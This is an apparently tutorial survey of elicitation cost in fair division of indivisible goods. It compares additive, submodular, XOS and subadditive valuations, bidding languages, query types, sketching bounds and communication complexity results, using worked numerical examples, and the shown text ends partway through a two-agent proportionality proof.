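# Expressiveness and elicitation cost: reporting additive, submodular and subadditive valuations over indivisible goods

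## Valuation classes, fairness standards and ways to count what an agent reports

Fair division is the study of how to share resources among people who have equal claims to them but different tastes. One branch deals with indivisible goods, which must each go whole to one recipient, such as a painting from an estate or a seat in a popular course. Combinatorial auctions, where a seller offers many different goods at once and buyers bid on sets of them, pose a similar problem with money added. In both settings only the participants know what they want, so whoever runs the procedure has to ask them.

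The simplest report to ask of each agent, or participant, is one number per good. The procedure then values any bundle, meaning any set of goods, at the sum of those numbers. *Fair Division with Binary Valuations* (Halpern, Psomas and colleagues, 2020) gives the classic cases in which the sum is wrong: two identical refrigerators, and a right shoe without its left one. Suppose an heir values a refrigerator at 300, has no use for a second, and values the family piano at 500. If she gets both refrigerators and her brother gets the piano, the procedure values her share at 600 and his at 500 by her numbers, so she appears to prefer her own. Her share is actually worth 300 to her, and she would swap. Reporting one number per good gave her no way to say that she needs only one refrigerator.

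A richer form would let her say it, but would take longer to fill in. Plaut and Roughgarden (2017), in *Communication Complexity of Discrete Fair Division*, note that richer valuations "allow for more expressiveness, but may be more difficult to elicit". Practical systems tend to use the short form. Spliddit, a not-for-profit website that divides goods for its users, asks for one value per good. Some designers ask for even less. Halpern and colleagues study agents who tick the goods they like, and Halpern and Shah (2021), in *Fair and Efficient Resource Allocation with Partial Information*, ask each agent to rank only her few favourite goods.

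### From additive to general valuations

There are n agents and m goods, and M is the set of all goods. A valuation is a function v that gives each bundle a number. The empty bundle is worth 0, and an extra good never lowers the value. A valuation that need meet only these two conditions is called general. Each narrower class adds a condition, and Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan (2002) proved in *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* that each class without complements strictly contains the next narrower one.

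| Class | Condition, for all bundles S and T | Example: value of any one, any two, all three goods |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | v(S) = the sum of v({g}) over the goods g in S | 2, 4, 6 |
| Submodular | v(S) + v(T) ≥ v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) | 2, 3, 4 |
| XOS | v(S) = max of a₁(S), …, a_k(S), each a_r additive | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Subadditive | v(S) + v(T) ≥ v(S ∪ T) | 2, 3, 5 |
| General | v(S) ≤ v(T) whenever S lies inside T | 2, 3, 6 |

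The right-hand column gives an example with one agent and three goods, where the value of a bundle depends only on how many goods it contains. If one, two and three goods are worth 2, 4 and 6 to her, each good adds 2, so the valuation is additive. Suppose instead that the goods partly replace one another, and the second and third each add only 1. The valuation is no longer additive, because she values two goods at 3 rather than 4. But a good still adds no more to a larger bundle than to a smaller one inside it. This rule of diminishing returns is equivalent to the submodular formula.

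If only the value of the full set changes, rising to 4.5, the third good adds 1.5 after the second added 1. The valuation is no longer submodular, because a good can now add more to a larger set. It is still XOS (also called fractionally subadditive), because the value of each set is the highest total that any of several additive lists gives it. Four lists are enough. One puts 1.5 on every good, and each of the other three puts 2 on a single good and nothing on the rest. Each list can represent one way to use the goods, which the agent chooses after she sees which goods she got.

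If the three goods together are worth 5, no collection of lists can represent the valuation. Some list would have to total 5, so its two highest entries would add up to at least 5 × 2/3, about 3.33, which is more than the 3 that the pair is worth. The valuation is still subadditive, because 2 + 3 = 5 and no split of the set makes the whole worth more than its parts. But an agent who already owns one good gains 1 from either of the others and 3 from both, so the remaining goods are complements for her. Lehmann and colleagues call such cases hidden complementarities, and for that reason regard submodularity as the proper formal definition of goods that never complement each other. If the three goods are worth 6, the whole is worth more than 2 + 3, so the valuation, like that of a pair of shoes, belongs only to the general class.

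Auction theory also relies on gross substitutes, a subclass of submodular valuations in which raising some prices never lowers demand for goods whose prices stay the same. Lehmann and colleagues show that the two classes differ using three goods worth 2, 2 and 4 to an agent whose total value is capped at 4. This valuation is submodular. At prices 0, 1 and 2, she does best buying goods 1 and 2, for a surplus of 3. If the price of good 1 rises to 2, she does best buying good 3 alone. The valuation violates gross substitutes because she drops good 2 even though its price hasn't changed.

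An additive valuation over m goods takes m numbers to report. A valuation in any of the wider classes can always be reported by listing a value for every non-empty bundle, which takes 2^m − 1 numbers. With 20 goods, the additive report has 20 numbers and the full list has 1,048,575, which would take about 121 days without a break at ten seconds an answer. Lehmann and colleagues treat each valuation as a point in a space of 2^m − 1 dimensions and show that the submodular ones fill a region of positive volume. Diminishing returns therefore restricts the numbers but does not let anyone work out some of them from the rest. The set of gross substitutes valuations has zero volume once there are three goods or more.

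These counts are worst cases, and many valuations have short descriptions. The agent with the capped total needs m + 1 numbers, one per good and one for the cap. An XOS valuation with k lists needs km numbers, and the heir could describe her value for the refrigerators with two lists. But a designer has to choose the reporting format before knowing the agents' valuations, and no short format covers the whole class. XOS notation doesn't help with submodular valuations either. The proof that every submodular valuation is XOS uses one list for each order in which the goods could arrive, and each list gives every good the value it adds on arrival. For 20 goods that means over 2 × 10^18 lists, far more than the number of bundles.

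### Standards for an allocation

An allocation divides all the goods among the agents, giving agent i the bundle A_i. It is envy-free (EF) if no agent prefers another's bundle, meaning v_i(A_i) ≥ v_i(A_j) for every pair of agents. It is proportional (Prop) if every agent gets at least 1/n of her value for all the goods, meaning v_i(A_i) ≥ v_i(M)/n.

With one good and two agents who both want it, neither standard can be met, because the agent who goes without envies the other and gets less than half of her value for the good. A c-approximation requires only a fraction c of the target (c-EF, for instance, requires v_i(A_i) ≥ c · v_i(A_j)), but an agent with nothing still fails it for every c > 0.

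For subadditive valuations, envy-freeness implies proportionality. An envy-free agent values her own bundle at least as much as each of the n bundles, and her values for the n bundles sum to at least v_i(M), so her own is worth at least v_i(M)/n to her. The implication can fail when goods are complements. If two agents each get one shoe of a pair and value a single shoe at zero, neither envies the other, but neither gets half the value of the pair.

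Larger instances can fail less obviously. In a survey, Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*, work through this one, with additive valuations:

| | g1 | g2 | g3 | g4 | g5 | Total | One third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 15 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 28 | 9.3 |
| Agent 2 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 29 | 9.7 |
| Agent 3 | 20 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 32 | 10.7 |

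Agent 3 needs either g1 or all four other goods to get a third of her total value. If she takes the four, only g1 remains for the other two agents. If she takes g1, agent 1 needs at least three of the four remaining goods and agent 2 needs at least two. So no proportional allocation exists, and therefore no envy-free one.

Researchers have responded with weaker standards:

- Envy-freeness up to one good (EF1): any envy of agent i towards agent j disappears after the removal of some one good from j's bundle.
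- Envy-freeness up to any good (EFX): the envy disappears whichever single good one removes. (Some authors exempt goods that the envious agent values at 0.)
- Proportionality up to one good (PROP1): each agent would reach 1/n of her total value if she received one more good from outside her bundle.
- Maximin share (MMS): each agent gets at least the most she could secure by splitting the goods into n bundles herself and receiving the worst one. In the instance above the shares are 6, 7 and 6.

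Besides fairness, another standard is welfare, the sum of the agents' values for what they receive. Three allocations of the same five goods show how much these standards differ.

| Agent 1 / agent 2 / agent 3 | Values | Welfare | PROP1 | EF1 | EFX | MMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g3, g4 / g2, g5 / g1 | 4, 12, 20 | 36 | yes | yes | no | no |
| g4, g5 / g2, g3 / g1 | 8, 10, 20 | 38 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
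| nothing / g2, g3, g4, g5 / g1 | 0, 22, 20 | 42 | yes | no | no | no |

The top row shows how weak EF1 is. Agent 1 values her own goods at 4 and agent 3's only good at 15, but this envy doesn't violate EF1 because removing that one good leaves agent 3 with nothing. The row fails EFX because agent 1 also envies agent 2, and removing g2 from agent 2's bundle still leaves g5, which she values at 6. The bottom row gives each good to an agent who values it most, which maximises welfare but leaves agent 1 with nothing. It still meets PROP1, because adding g1 alone would give her more than a third of her total value. A PROP1 guarantee can therefore be worth very little to an agent. Exact MMS allocations may not exist, even for additive valuations, so theorems usually guarantee only a fraction of the share.

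### Numbers, queries and bits

Researchers measure elicitation cost, meaning what agents must convey, in numbers reported, queries answered or bits sent. Numbers suit a form that agents fill in once. A procedure that asks as it goes can be more selective, and three types of question recur:

- Value query: what is this bundle worth? The answer is the number v(S).
- Comparison query: which of these two bundles do you prefer? The answer is one bit.
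- Demand query: which bundle would you buy at these prices? The answer is a bundle S that maximises v(S) minus the sum of its goods' prices.

Value queries are useful even for additive valuations, where m queries, one per good, reveal the whole valuation. Dupré la Tour and Igarashi (2026), in *Computing EF1 Allocations with Few Value Queries*, point out that a procedure can query a large bundle directly, and so may reach a fair allocation without learning the value of each good. They count queries separately from computation.

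Yamagata and Sumita (2026) note in *Witness-Certified Fair Division with Comparison Queries* that two value queries settle any comparison, while no number of comparisons determines a value. Demand queries are stronger than value queries. Blumrosen and Nisan (2005) proved in *On the Computational Power of Iterative Auctions I* that a modest number of demand queries can simulate any value query. The simulation builds the bundle one good at a time. It prices the goods already added at zero, prices all others too high for the agent to buy, and then varies the price of the next good to find where she stops buying it. That price is the value the good adds, and these added values sum to the bundle's value.

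The reverse can take exponentially many queries, as a submodular valuation over 20 goods shows. Suppose a bundle of k goods is worth 2k for k up to 9, a bundle of ten is worth 19, and any larger bundle is worth 20, except that one secret bundle of ten is also worth 20. At a price of 1 per good, the secret bundle gives a surplus of 10 and every other bundle gives at most 9, so one demand query finds it. With value queries, the only way to find it is to try bundles of ten one at a time, and there are 184,756 of them.

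Bits are the most general measure. Each agent knows only her own valuation, and a protocol specifies who sends what, given the messages so far. Its cost is the number of bits it uses on the worst possible valuations. Communication complexity is the lowest such cost among all protocols that solve the task:

D = min over protocols Γ of ( max over valuations v₁, …, v_n of the bits Γ uses )

Randomised protocols may flip coins and must be correct with probability at least 2/3. Theorems mostly classify tasks by how fast their cost grows with m, counting polynomial growth (such as m or m²) as easy and exponential growth as hard.

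Since the answer to a comparison is one bit, any procedure that uses few comparisons is also a protocol that uses few bits, and any lower bound on bits is a lower bound on comparisons. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic Comparison-Query Complexity for EF1 Allocations*, stress that a protocol that uses few bits does not necessarily give a procedure that uses few comparisons, because protocols allow other kinds of messages. For example, if n agents share one valuation, one of them can work out an EF1 allocation privately and announce it with n − 1 cut points, because some EF1 allocation always divides a row of the goods into n intervals. A procedure limited to comparison queries has to find such an allocation without seeing any numerical values.

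All three measures leave out human effort. Parkes (2006), in *Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*, separates the effort of sending bids from the effort of working out what to bid, and notes that valuing even one bundle can be hard. An airline bidding for landing slots has to solve scheduling, marketing and pricing problems before it can name a figure. A demand query counts as one question, but the agent has to search all the bundles for the best buy to answer it. Counting comparisons has a milder version of the same problem. Lin and colleagues argue that people can compare bundles reliably because they need not put a number on either, which is plausible for small bundles. But asking which half of 1,400 goods an agent prefers also counts as one bit, though it is much harder to answer.

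*Fairly Allocating Many Goods with Few Queries* (Oh, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2018) reports that ten siblings used Spliddit to divide roughly 1,400 goods and prepared a spreadsheet with a value for each. Additive reports from all ten siblings would contain about 14,000 numbers. This count does not measure how long the siblings took or how much they trusted the entries.

### Three tasks

How much agents with richer valuations must report depends heavily on what the designer needs the answers for. The most demanding aim is to learn each agent's whole valuation. With 20 goods and three agents whose valuations are not additive, this can take more than three million numbers.

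Finding a good allocation may take far less information than a full report contains. There are about 3.5 billion ways to give 20 goods to three agents, so 32 bits are enough to specify any one of them, and most of a full report never affects the choice. Parkes gives the example of a one-good auction with three bidders who value the good at 10, 8 and 6. The price rises until it is just above 8, when the second bidder drops out. The good goes to the bidder who values it most, but the auctioneer never learns that she would have paid 10, and the third bidder never has to say anything. Targets such as EF1 may also need less than a full report, because some allocation always meets them and the only task is to find one. Verifying a finished allocation is a separate problem, and Yamagata and Sumita show that it can be impossible to verify EF1 from comparisons alone when agents may break ties as they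 like.

Deciding whether an exactly fair allocation exists, and producing one if it does, is a different task. One example is enough to show that a fair allocation exists, but showing that none exists requires ruling out every allocation. In the five-good instance a few sums were enough, because a few numbers determine the value of every bundle when valuations are additive. When a valuation can have an exceptional value on just one of 184,756 bundles, the value of a single unexamined bundle can change the answer from "no" to "yes". Plaut and Roughgarden found that with three or more agents this task requires exponentially many bits of communication, even for submodular valuations.

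Fair allocation problems can also take a long time to solve, even when agents have little to report. If every agent values each of the m goods at either 0 or 1, a complete report takes m bits per agent. *Algorithmic Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items* (Aziz, Li and colleagues, 2022) notes that even in this case, deciding whether an envy-free allocation exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all instances.

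## Theorems on reporting a whole valuation

To collect complete valuations, a designer needs a bidding language, the auction theorists' term for a notation in which agents can write their valuations down. Nisan's *Bidding and Allocation in Combinatorial Auctions* treats the choice of language as a trade-off between expressiveness and simplicity. Agents should be able to state any valuation, and the important ones briefly, but people must also be able to understand the language and the auctioneer must be able to compute with the reported valuations.

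### Bidding languages

The basic unit is the atomic bid (S, p), an offer to pay up to p for any bundle that contains S. Agents can combine atomic bids in two ways:

- OR: the agent will take any number of the offers, as long as their bundles do not overlap, and pay for all of them. A bundle's value is the highest total from non-overlapping offers inside it.
- XOR: the agent will take at most one of the offers. A bundle's value is the highest single price among the offers inside it.

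The heir who needs only one refrigerator can't express her valuation with OR bids, because a bid of 300 on each of two refrigerators values the pair at 600. If she joins the same two bids with XOR, the pair is valued at 300. Nisan shows that OR bids express exactly the valuations without substitutes, in which two disjoint bundles are never worth less together than the sum of their separate values. XOR bids can express every valuation, since an agent can list each bundle with its value.

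That list can be very long, even for simple valuations. Suppose an agent values each of m goods at 1 and the values add up. In OR she needs m atomic bids. In XOR, the value of a bundle of k goods must come from a single atomic bid, priced at k, on goods in that bundle. Any smaller bundle is worth less than k, so the bid must be on the whole bundle. She therefore needs one atomic bid for every non-empty bundle, or 2^m − 1 in total. With 20 goods, that is 20 atomic bids in OR and 1,048,575 in XOR.

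Mixed languages avoid some of these blow-ups. In the OR-of-XORs language, the heir offers 300 for either refrigerator, OR 500 for the piano. This takes three atomic bids, where pure XOR takes five. The same language suits an agent who finds all the goods interchangeable and values each additional one no more than the last. Her first XOR clause offers her value for a first good on any one good, her second clause offers her value for a second good on any one good, and so on. For 20 goods, she needs at most 400 atomic bids.

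But no mixture of this kind is best for every valuation. Nisan proves that OR-of-XORs and XOR-of-ORs each give short reports for some valuations that take exponentially many atomic bids in the other. In one of his examples, an agent faces equal numbers of red and blue goods and can use only one colour, so k red goods and l blue goods are worth max(k, l). As an XOS valuation this has two clauses, one that puts 1 on every red good and one that puts 1 on every blue good. With ten goods of each colour, she writes 20 numbers in XOS, whereas pure XOR needs an offer for each of the 2,046 non-empty bundles of a single colour.

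Nisan's strongest language uses only OR bids but lets agents include nonexistent "phantom" goods in them. If the heir adds the same phantom good to both refrigerator bids, the two offers overlap and the auctioneer can accept only one. Nisan proves that such bids can represent any formula built from ORs and XORs without becoming much longer. But working out a bundle's value from OR bids is NP-complete, because it means searching for the best set of offers that do not overlap. Endriss (2009) gives the proof in *Bidding Languages*, a set of lecture slides.

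### Counting valuations

No language can give every submodular valuation a short report, because there are too many such valuations. A report of L bits can take only 2^L forms, so a language that covers N different valuations must use at least log₂ N bits for some of them.

The valuations to count come from matroids. A matroid designates some bundles as independent, under rules that generalise linear independence among vectors, and its rank function assigns each bundle the size of its largest independent subset. Every rank function is submodular and satisfies gross substitutes (Balcan and Harvey, 2010, *Submodular Functions*).

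Take 20 goods, numbered 1 to 20. Sort the 184,756 bundles of ten into 20 groups, according to the remainder that the sum of each bundle's numbers leaves after division by 20. The largest group has at least 9,238 bundles. No two of these share nine goods, because the two goods in which they differed would then have to leave the same remainder, and no two of the numbers from 1 to 20 do. Now label any of the bundles in this group as flawed, in any combination, and define a valuation as follows:

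- a bundle of fewer than ten goods is worth the number of goods in it;
- a flawed bundle is worth 9;
- every other bundle of ten or more is worth 10.

Every choice of flawed bundles produces a matroid rank function because no two of the bundles share nine goods. If two did, the tenth good of one would add nothing to the shared nine but would add 1 to the other flawed bundle, which violates diminishing returns. These choices give at least 2^9,238 different valuations, so in any language some agent needs at least 9,238 bits to report its valuation. The same argument gives about 5.2 million bits for 30 goods and 3.4 billion for 40.

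Economists had asked whether gross substitutes valuations, for which a welfare-maximizing allocation is easy to compute, might also have a short complete description. Knuth's 1974 proof that the number of matroids grows doubly exponentially with the number of elements rules this out, because matroid rank functions are gross substitutes valuations. *Universal set families for maximization of nonnegative submodular and XOS functions* (2026) contrasts the general case with matroids that come from vectors, which are a minority and whose rank functions all have descriptions of polynomial size.

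### Learning a valuation by asking questions

If a valuation does have a short description, a procedure may be able to find it without making the agent write it. Computational learning theory has long studied how to identify an unknown function by asking for its value at chosen points. Zinkevich, Blum and Sandholm applied that theory to auctions in 2003, Jackson joined them in a follow-up paper, and Lahaie and Parkes extended the approach to demand queries. In *Learning Valuation Functions*, Balcan, Constantin and colleagues (2011) list the classes that this work learned exactly: read-once formulas, "toolbox" valuations, polynomials, linear-threshold functions, and maxima or sums over bundles. They point out that all of these are much narrower than the submodular or XOS class.

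A read-once formula combines the goods by sums and maxima and uses each good once. The heir's formula is max(refrigerator 1, refrigerator 2) + piano, and the formula for the agent who wants one colour is the maximum of two sums. To learn such a formula, the learner asks for the value of each good and then of each pair. The formula joins two goods by a sum if the pair is worth the sum of their values, and by a maximum if it is worth only the larger value. These answers determine the formula. With 20 goods, this takes 20 + 190 = 210 value queries.

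A toolbox valuation models goods that are complements. Each job on the agent's list needs a particular bundle of tools, and a set of goods is worth the total value of the jobs it makes possible. The learner asks for the value of all the goods, then removes them one at a time, putting a good back whenever its removal would bring the value to zero. The remaining goods are exactly the bundle for one job. The learner subtracts that job's contribution from all answers and starts again. Learning five jobs over 20 goods takes about 100 queries, although the valuation is not subadditive.

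Some valuations with complements can therefore be learned with few queries, while the count above implies that some gross substitutes valuations require many. For the 20-good family, each of the 9,238 bundles needs its own value query, because the value of one gives no information about the others. Even with demand queries, each answer names a bundle, which takes at most 20 bits, so identifying one of 2^9,238 valuations takes at least 462 queries. With 40 goods, the minimum is over 86 million.

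A valuation with a short description can still take more than polynomially many queries to learn. *Sketching Valuation Functions* (Badanidiyuru, Dobzinski and colleagues, 2011) proves this for OXS valuations, a subclass of gross substitutes that agents can write as an OR of XORs over single goods. Suppose there are 10,000 goods, each worth 1 to an agent who can use at most 500 in total and at most 50 from some secret bundle of 500. Her full report would just name that bundle and the two limits. But a value query reveals that the secret bundle exists only if the queried bundle contains more than 50 of the secret goods and fewer than 450 others. A bundle of 500 chosen without knowledge of the secret contains about 25 of them, so nearly every answer is the same as if there were no secret bundle, although the secret bundle itself is worth 50 instead of 500. The paper shows that no polynomial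 number of value queries is enough to learn such valuations, even to within a factor of roughly √m. Demand queries do not help, because for gross substitutes valuations each one can be answered using polynomially many value queries.

Demand queries add more outside gross substitutes. If the learner has a guess at the valuation, it can price each bundle at its guessed value and ask the agent what she would buy. If she picks a bundle that gives her positive surplus, the guess is too low for that bundle, and the learner has a counterexample. Balcan and colleagues note that this burdens the agent, who may have to consider as many as 2^m prices. They propose a simpler query, where the learner quotes one price for one bundle and sees whether the agent buys. Many of their guarantees still hold, even though each answer is now one bit.

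### Approximate reports

The 2^9,238 valuations are all nearly the same. Each differs from the capped valuation min(number of goods, 10) by at most 1, and only on a few bundles worth 10. A designer who accepts 90% accuracy could use this formula for all of them without asking any questions. So the counting argument rules out short exact reports but implies little about approximate ones.

A c-sketch of a valuation v is a function g that takes only polynomially many bits to write down and satisfies

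c · v(S) ≤ g(S) ≤ v(S) for every bundle S.

Any subadditive valuation has a trivial sketch that reports the m single-good values and values each bundle at the value of its best good. A bundle is worth at most m times its best good, so c = 1/m. In 2009, Goemans, Harvey, Iwata and Mirrokni improved this to roughly 1/√m for submodular valuations, using polynomially many value queries. Badanidiyuru and colleagues extended the result to subadditive valuations, but used demand queries.

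Both proofs fit an ellipsoid inside a high-dimensional shape that encodes the valuation. Cohavi and Dobzinski (2018) found a more elementary argument in *Faster and Simpler Sketches of Valuation Functions*. It is easiest to follow for an XOS valuation whose clauses contain only 0s and 1s. Each clause is then a list of wanted goods, and a bundle is worth the largest number of its goods that appear together on one list.

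Suppose there are 100 goods, and the aim is to recognise bundles worth 40. The designer collects non-overlapping bundles, each with 20 goods and worth 20, until no more can be added, which gives at most five. The report consists of these bundles, so it takes one label per good. To rate a new bundle S, the designer counts the goods S shares with each collected bundle and takes the largest count.

This count never exceeds the value of S, because every collected bundle lies on a single list. There is also a lower bound. A bundle S worth 40 contains 40 goods from one list, and at least 20 of them must be in the collected bundles. Otherwise more than 20 would be left over, and 20 of those would have made another bundle for the collection. Since there are at most five collected bundles, one of them contains at least four of these goods, so the sketch's value for S is at least 4, a tenth of the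 true value.

The designer repeats this for each possible value and takes the highest rating. For low values, single goods are enough. In general this guarantees at least 1/(4√m) of the true value. For valuations whose clauses contain other numbers, Cohavi and Dobzinski sort the goods into price bands that double in width, which adds another logarithmic factor. Their procedure needs on the order of m^1.5 · log³ m value queries for submodular valuations. For subadditive valuations, it needs about m value queries and √m · log³ m demand queries.

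### Limits on sketches

For XOS valuations, the square root is close to the best possible. Badanidiyuru and colleagues prove this by arranging p² goods in a square grid, where p is prime. The graph of each polynomial of degree at most d, with arithmetic modulo p, gives a bundle of p goods, one per column. Two different bundles share at most d goods, because two such polynomials agree in at most d places. Any selection of these bundles can serve as an agent's lists, and she then values each selected bundle at p and each unselected one at d or less.

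A sketch that guarantees a fraction c > d/p of the true value must distinguish every selection of polynomials, so it needs at least one bit per polynomial. With p = 97 there are 9,409 goods, and the polynomials of degree at most 4 give about 8.6 billion bundles. Any sketch that guarantees more than 4/97 of the true value therefore takes at least about 8.6 billion bits for some agent.

The known bounds for submodular valuations don't match. The best known sketches achieve about m^(−1/2), and Balcan and Harvey show that even gross substitutes valuations have no sketch much better than m^(−1/3). Their proof uses a family of matroids in which superpolynomially many bundles can each have either a high or a low rank, independently of the others. The construction resembles the flawed-bundle example but is far more elaborate, and the gap between its high and low values grows with m instead of staying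 at 9 against 10. The high value is the cube root of m and the low value is at least 8 log 8, so the high value exceeds the low one, as the construction requires, only when there are thousands of goods.

The type of question matters more for subadditive valuations. Badanidiyuru and colleagues prove that a deterministic procedure limited to polynomially many value queries cannot guarantee better than about 1/m, which is hardly better than reporting only the values of single goods. In their proof, the answers the procedure receives fit both a smooth valuation that depends only on the number of goods in a bundle and another subadditive valuation in which one large bundle is worth far less.

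### What the guarantee means for 100 goods

Goemans and colleagues showed that the square root of an additive function is enough to approximate a submodular valuation to a factor of 1/√m, which is a tenth for 100 goods. The sketch gives each good j a weight w_j and values a bundle at the square root of its total weight. For 100 goods it consists of 100 numbers, as many as an additive report.

The loss can be large even when the valuation is additive. If each of 100 goods is worth 1, no weight can exceed 1, because the sketch must not overrate any single good. The sketch therefore rates the full set at 10 or less, although the set is worth 100. An additive report of the same length would be exact here, but for an agent who wants only one good, it would overrate the full set a hundredfold.

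Fairness and welfare guarantees weaken by the same factor. If no agent prefers another's bundle according to the sketches, then each agent's true value for her own bundle is at least a tenth of her true value for any other agent's. An allocation that maximises the total of the sketches achieves at least a tenth of the best welfare. When there are few agents, a procedure that requires much less information from them can give a better welfare guarantee. If each agent reports only her value for all the goods together, and the agent with the highest value gets everything, the welfare is at least 1/n of the best possible, or a third with three agents.

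The procedures that find sketches by asking queries guarantee a ratio below 1/10. Cohavi and Dobzinski prove a ratio of order 1/(√m · log m) for submodular valuations, which for 100 goods is about 1/66 with logarithms to base 2 and constants left out. For subadditive valuations they prove 1/(√m · log³ m), or about 1/2,900, which is worse than the 1/100 from valuing each bundle at the value of its best single good. These theorems describe how error grows as m becomes very large, so a designer with 100 goods can't use them to predict how accurate a report will be. They are also worst-case bounds, so a sketch may do much better on the valuations that agents actually have.

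### Narrower classes and easier targets

Some classes have much better sketches. A coverage valuation arises when each good reaches some set of people, as an advertising slot does, and a bundle is worth the number of people it reaches at least once. Badanidiyuru and colleagues show that a suitably weighted random sample of people approximates the value of every bundle as closely as the designer likes. *Sketching Intersection Profiles* (Chierichetti, Panconesi and colleagues, 2026) shows that about m² bits are necessary and sufficient for such reports, up to logarithmic factors, where the earlier method needed about m³. The lower bound uses 2^(constant · m²) valuations, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, such that any two differ by more than 0.1 on some bundle. No single report can give every value of two of these valuations to within 0.05, so each valuation needs its own report, and some reports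 must have at least about constant · m² bits.

Randomness in the goods' values can help too. Vojnović and Wang's *Sketching Stochastic Valuation Functions* considers bundles of at most k goods whose values are independent random quantities. A bundle's value is an average over those quantities, such as the expected performance of the best member of a team. For a broad range of such valuations, the designer can estimate the value of any such bundle to within a constant factor by preparing, separately for each good, a list of about k log k possible values with their probabilities. This assumes the designer knows the probability distributions, which in a fair division problem would usually have to come from the agents.

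A report may also need to be accurate only on typical bundles. In Balcan and Harvey's learning model, the learner sees the values of randomly drawn bundles and must then predict the values of most further bundles from the same distribution to within some factor. If the distribution includes each good independently of the others, a constant factor is achievable for submodular valuations in which no good ever adds more than 1 and every non-empty bundle is worth at least 1, because their values concentrate tightly around an average. With an arbitrary distribution, the best possible guarantee for submodular valuations again lies between about m^(−1/2) and m^(−1/3). Badanidiyuru and colleagues prove that any class with short sketches is learnable in this model from a number of samples proportional to the sketch's length, if one ignores computing time. Elicitation with trained models also relies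 on agents' actual valuations being more regular than the worst case.

A designer might also accept a report that works for only one purpose. In *On Simultaneous Two-player Combinatorial Auctions* (2017), an agent with 0/1 lists reports a few of them, chosen by a score that rewards long lists and penalises overlap. When she reports two lists, a good on one of them scores 3/8 and a good on both scores 1/2. Two disjoint lists of ten goods therefore score 7.5 and two identical ones score 5, so she would report the disjoint pair.

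Černý, Úradník and colleagues (2026), in *Active Value Querying to Minimize Additive Error in Subadditive Set Function Learning*, study what a designer can do with very few value queries, perhaps ten or twenty. Their procedure starts from the values of the single goods and of the full set, and works out the lowest and highest value that every other bundle could have. If three goods are worth 2 each and 4.5 together, for example, any pair is worth at most 2 + 2 = 4 and at least 4.5 − 2 = 2.5, because the third good can't add more than its own value. The procedure then queries the bundles expected to most reduce the gap between the highest and lowest values, summed over all bundles, given a prior distribution over valuations. In their experiments, this reduced the uncertainty faster than naive ways of choosing bundles.

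Assumptions about the class of a valuation can replace some of the questions put to the agent. Černý and colleagues construct a case in which the known values completely determine a subadditive valuation if extra goods never lower its value. Without that assumption, the total gap between the upper and lower bounds grows exponentially with m. Assuming a narrower class, such as XOS, tightens the bounds further. These bounds are reliable only if the agent's valuation belongs to the assumed class. Otherwise, the calculated lower bound for a bundle can exceed the upper bound.

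## Communication theorems for exactly fair division

Agents who want a fair allocation don't have to report their full valuations to each other. Plaut and Roughgarden determine how much they must communicate. For a given standard, EF or Prop, and a fraction c, the agents must find an allocation that meets c-EF or c-Prop, or establish that none exists. The task counts as easy if the worst-case number of bits grows polynomially with m, and as hard if it grows exponentially.

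With three or more agents, the task is hard for both standards and every c above 0, even if all valuations are submodular and the agents may flip coins. With two agents and no coin flips, the difficulty depends on the valuation class and on c:

| Valuations | c-EF | c-Prop |
|---|---|---|
| General | hard for every c > 0 | hard for every c > 0 |
| Subadditive | easy for c ≤ 1/2, hard for c > 1/2 | easy for c ≤ 2/3, hard for c > 2/3 |
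| Submodular | easy for c < 1, hard for c = 1 | easy for every c ≤ 1 |

Additive valuations need no row because each agent can send her m numbers. In every row, a higher c is at least as hard as a lower one. Plaut and Roughgarden say they have no simple proof of this, although it seems obvious. The two-agent case also matters in practice, because divorces have two parties and the commercial website Fair Outcomes accepts only two.

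### Cut and choose

For two agents, an allocation splits the goods into two sides. An agent is content with a side if receiving it, while the other agent receives the rest, would meet the standard from her point of view. All the deterministic protocols begin with agent 1 looking for a split in which she would be content with either side. If she finds one, she names it and agent 2 takes the side he prefers. With 20 goods, this takes 20 bits plus his choice.

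The step relies on agent 2 being content with at least one side of any split. For EF this always holds, because he envies no one if he gets the side he values more. For Prop it holds if his valuation is subadditive, since the values of the two sides then sum to at least v(M) and the better side is worth at least half of that. With complements, such as the pair of shoes, neither side may give him his proportional share.

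The case is harder when agent 1 has no such split. She is then content with exactly one side of every split, and agent 2 needs to know which side. With 20 goods there are 524,288 splits, so she can't list her answers one by one.

### Proportionality for submodular agents

Suppose agent 1 values three goods as in the first row of numbers:

| Bundle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
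| Her valuation v | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Stand-in χ | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 10 |

Her valuation is submodular, and her proportional share is 5. If she splits the goods, she gets 2 against 9, 3 against 8, or 6 against 4. No split leaves her content with either half, so cut and choose fails. The protocol runs as follows:

1. Agent 1 looks for a split with both sides worth at least half of v(M). If she finds one, she sends it and agent 2 chooses.
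2. Otherwise she adds the goods one at a time, in an order both agents know, and sends the value that each one adds. Here these marginals are 2, then 4 − 2 = 2, then 10 − 4 = 6. She also sends the best bundle that falls short of her share, {1, 2}, and the fraction of the share that it provides, 4/5.
3. Agent 2 treats the marginals as an additive valuation χ. He looks for a bundle S with χ(S) at least half of v(M) whose remainder gives him his own share. If he finds one, agent 1 gets S.
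4. If he finds none, no proportional allocation exists. He works out his own best bundle that falls short. Whichever agent's bundle provides the higher fraction of a share gets that bundle, and the other agent gets the rest.

The stand-in χ undervalues both {2} and {2, 3} by 1, but it is always on the same side of 5 as the true valuation, which is all agent 2 needs. The proof has two parts.

First, χ(S) is never more than v(S). If agent 1 adds only the goods in S, in the same order, each good joins a subset of the goods it joined when she added them all, so by diminishing returns it adds at least as much value. For example, good 2 adds 2 after good 1 but 3 by itself.

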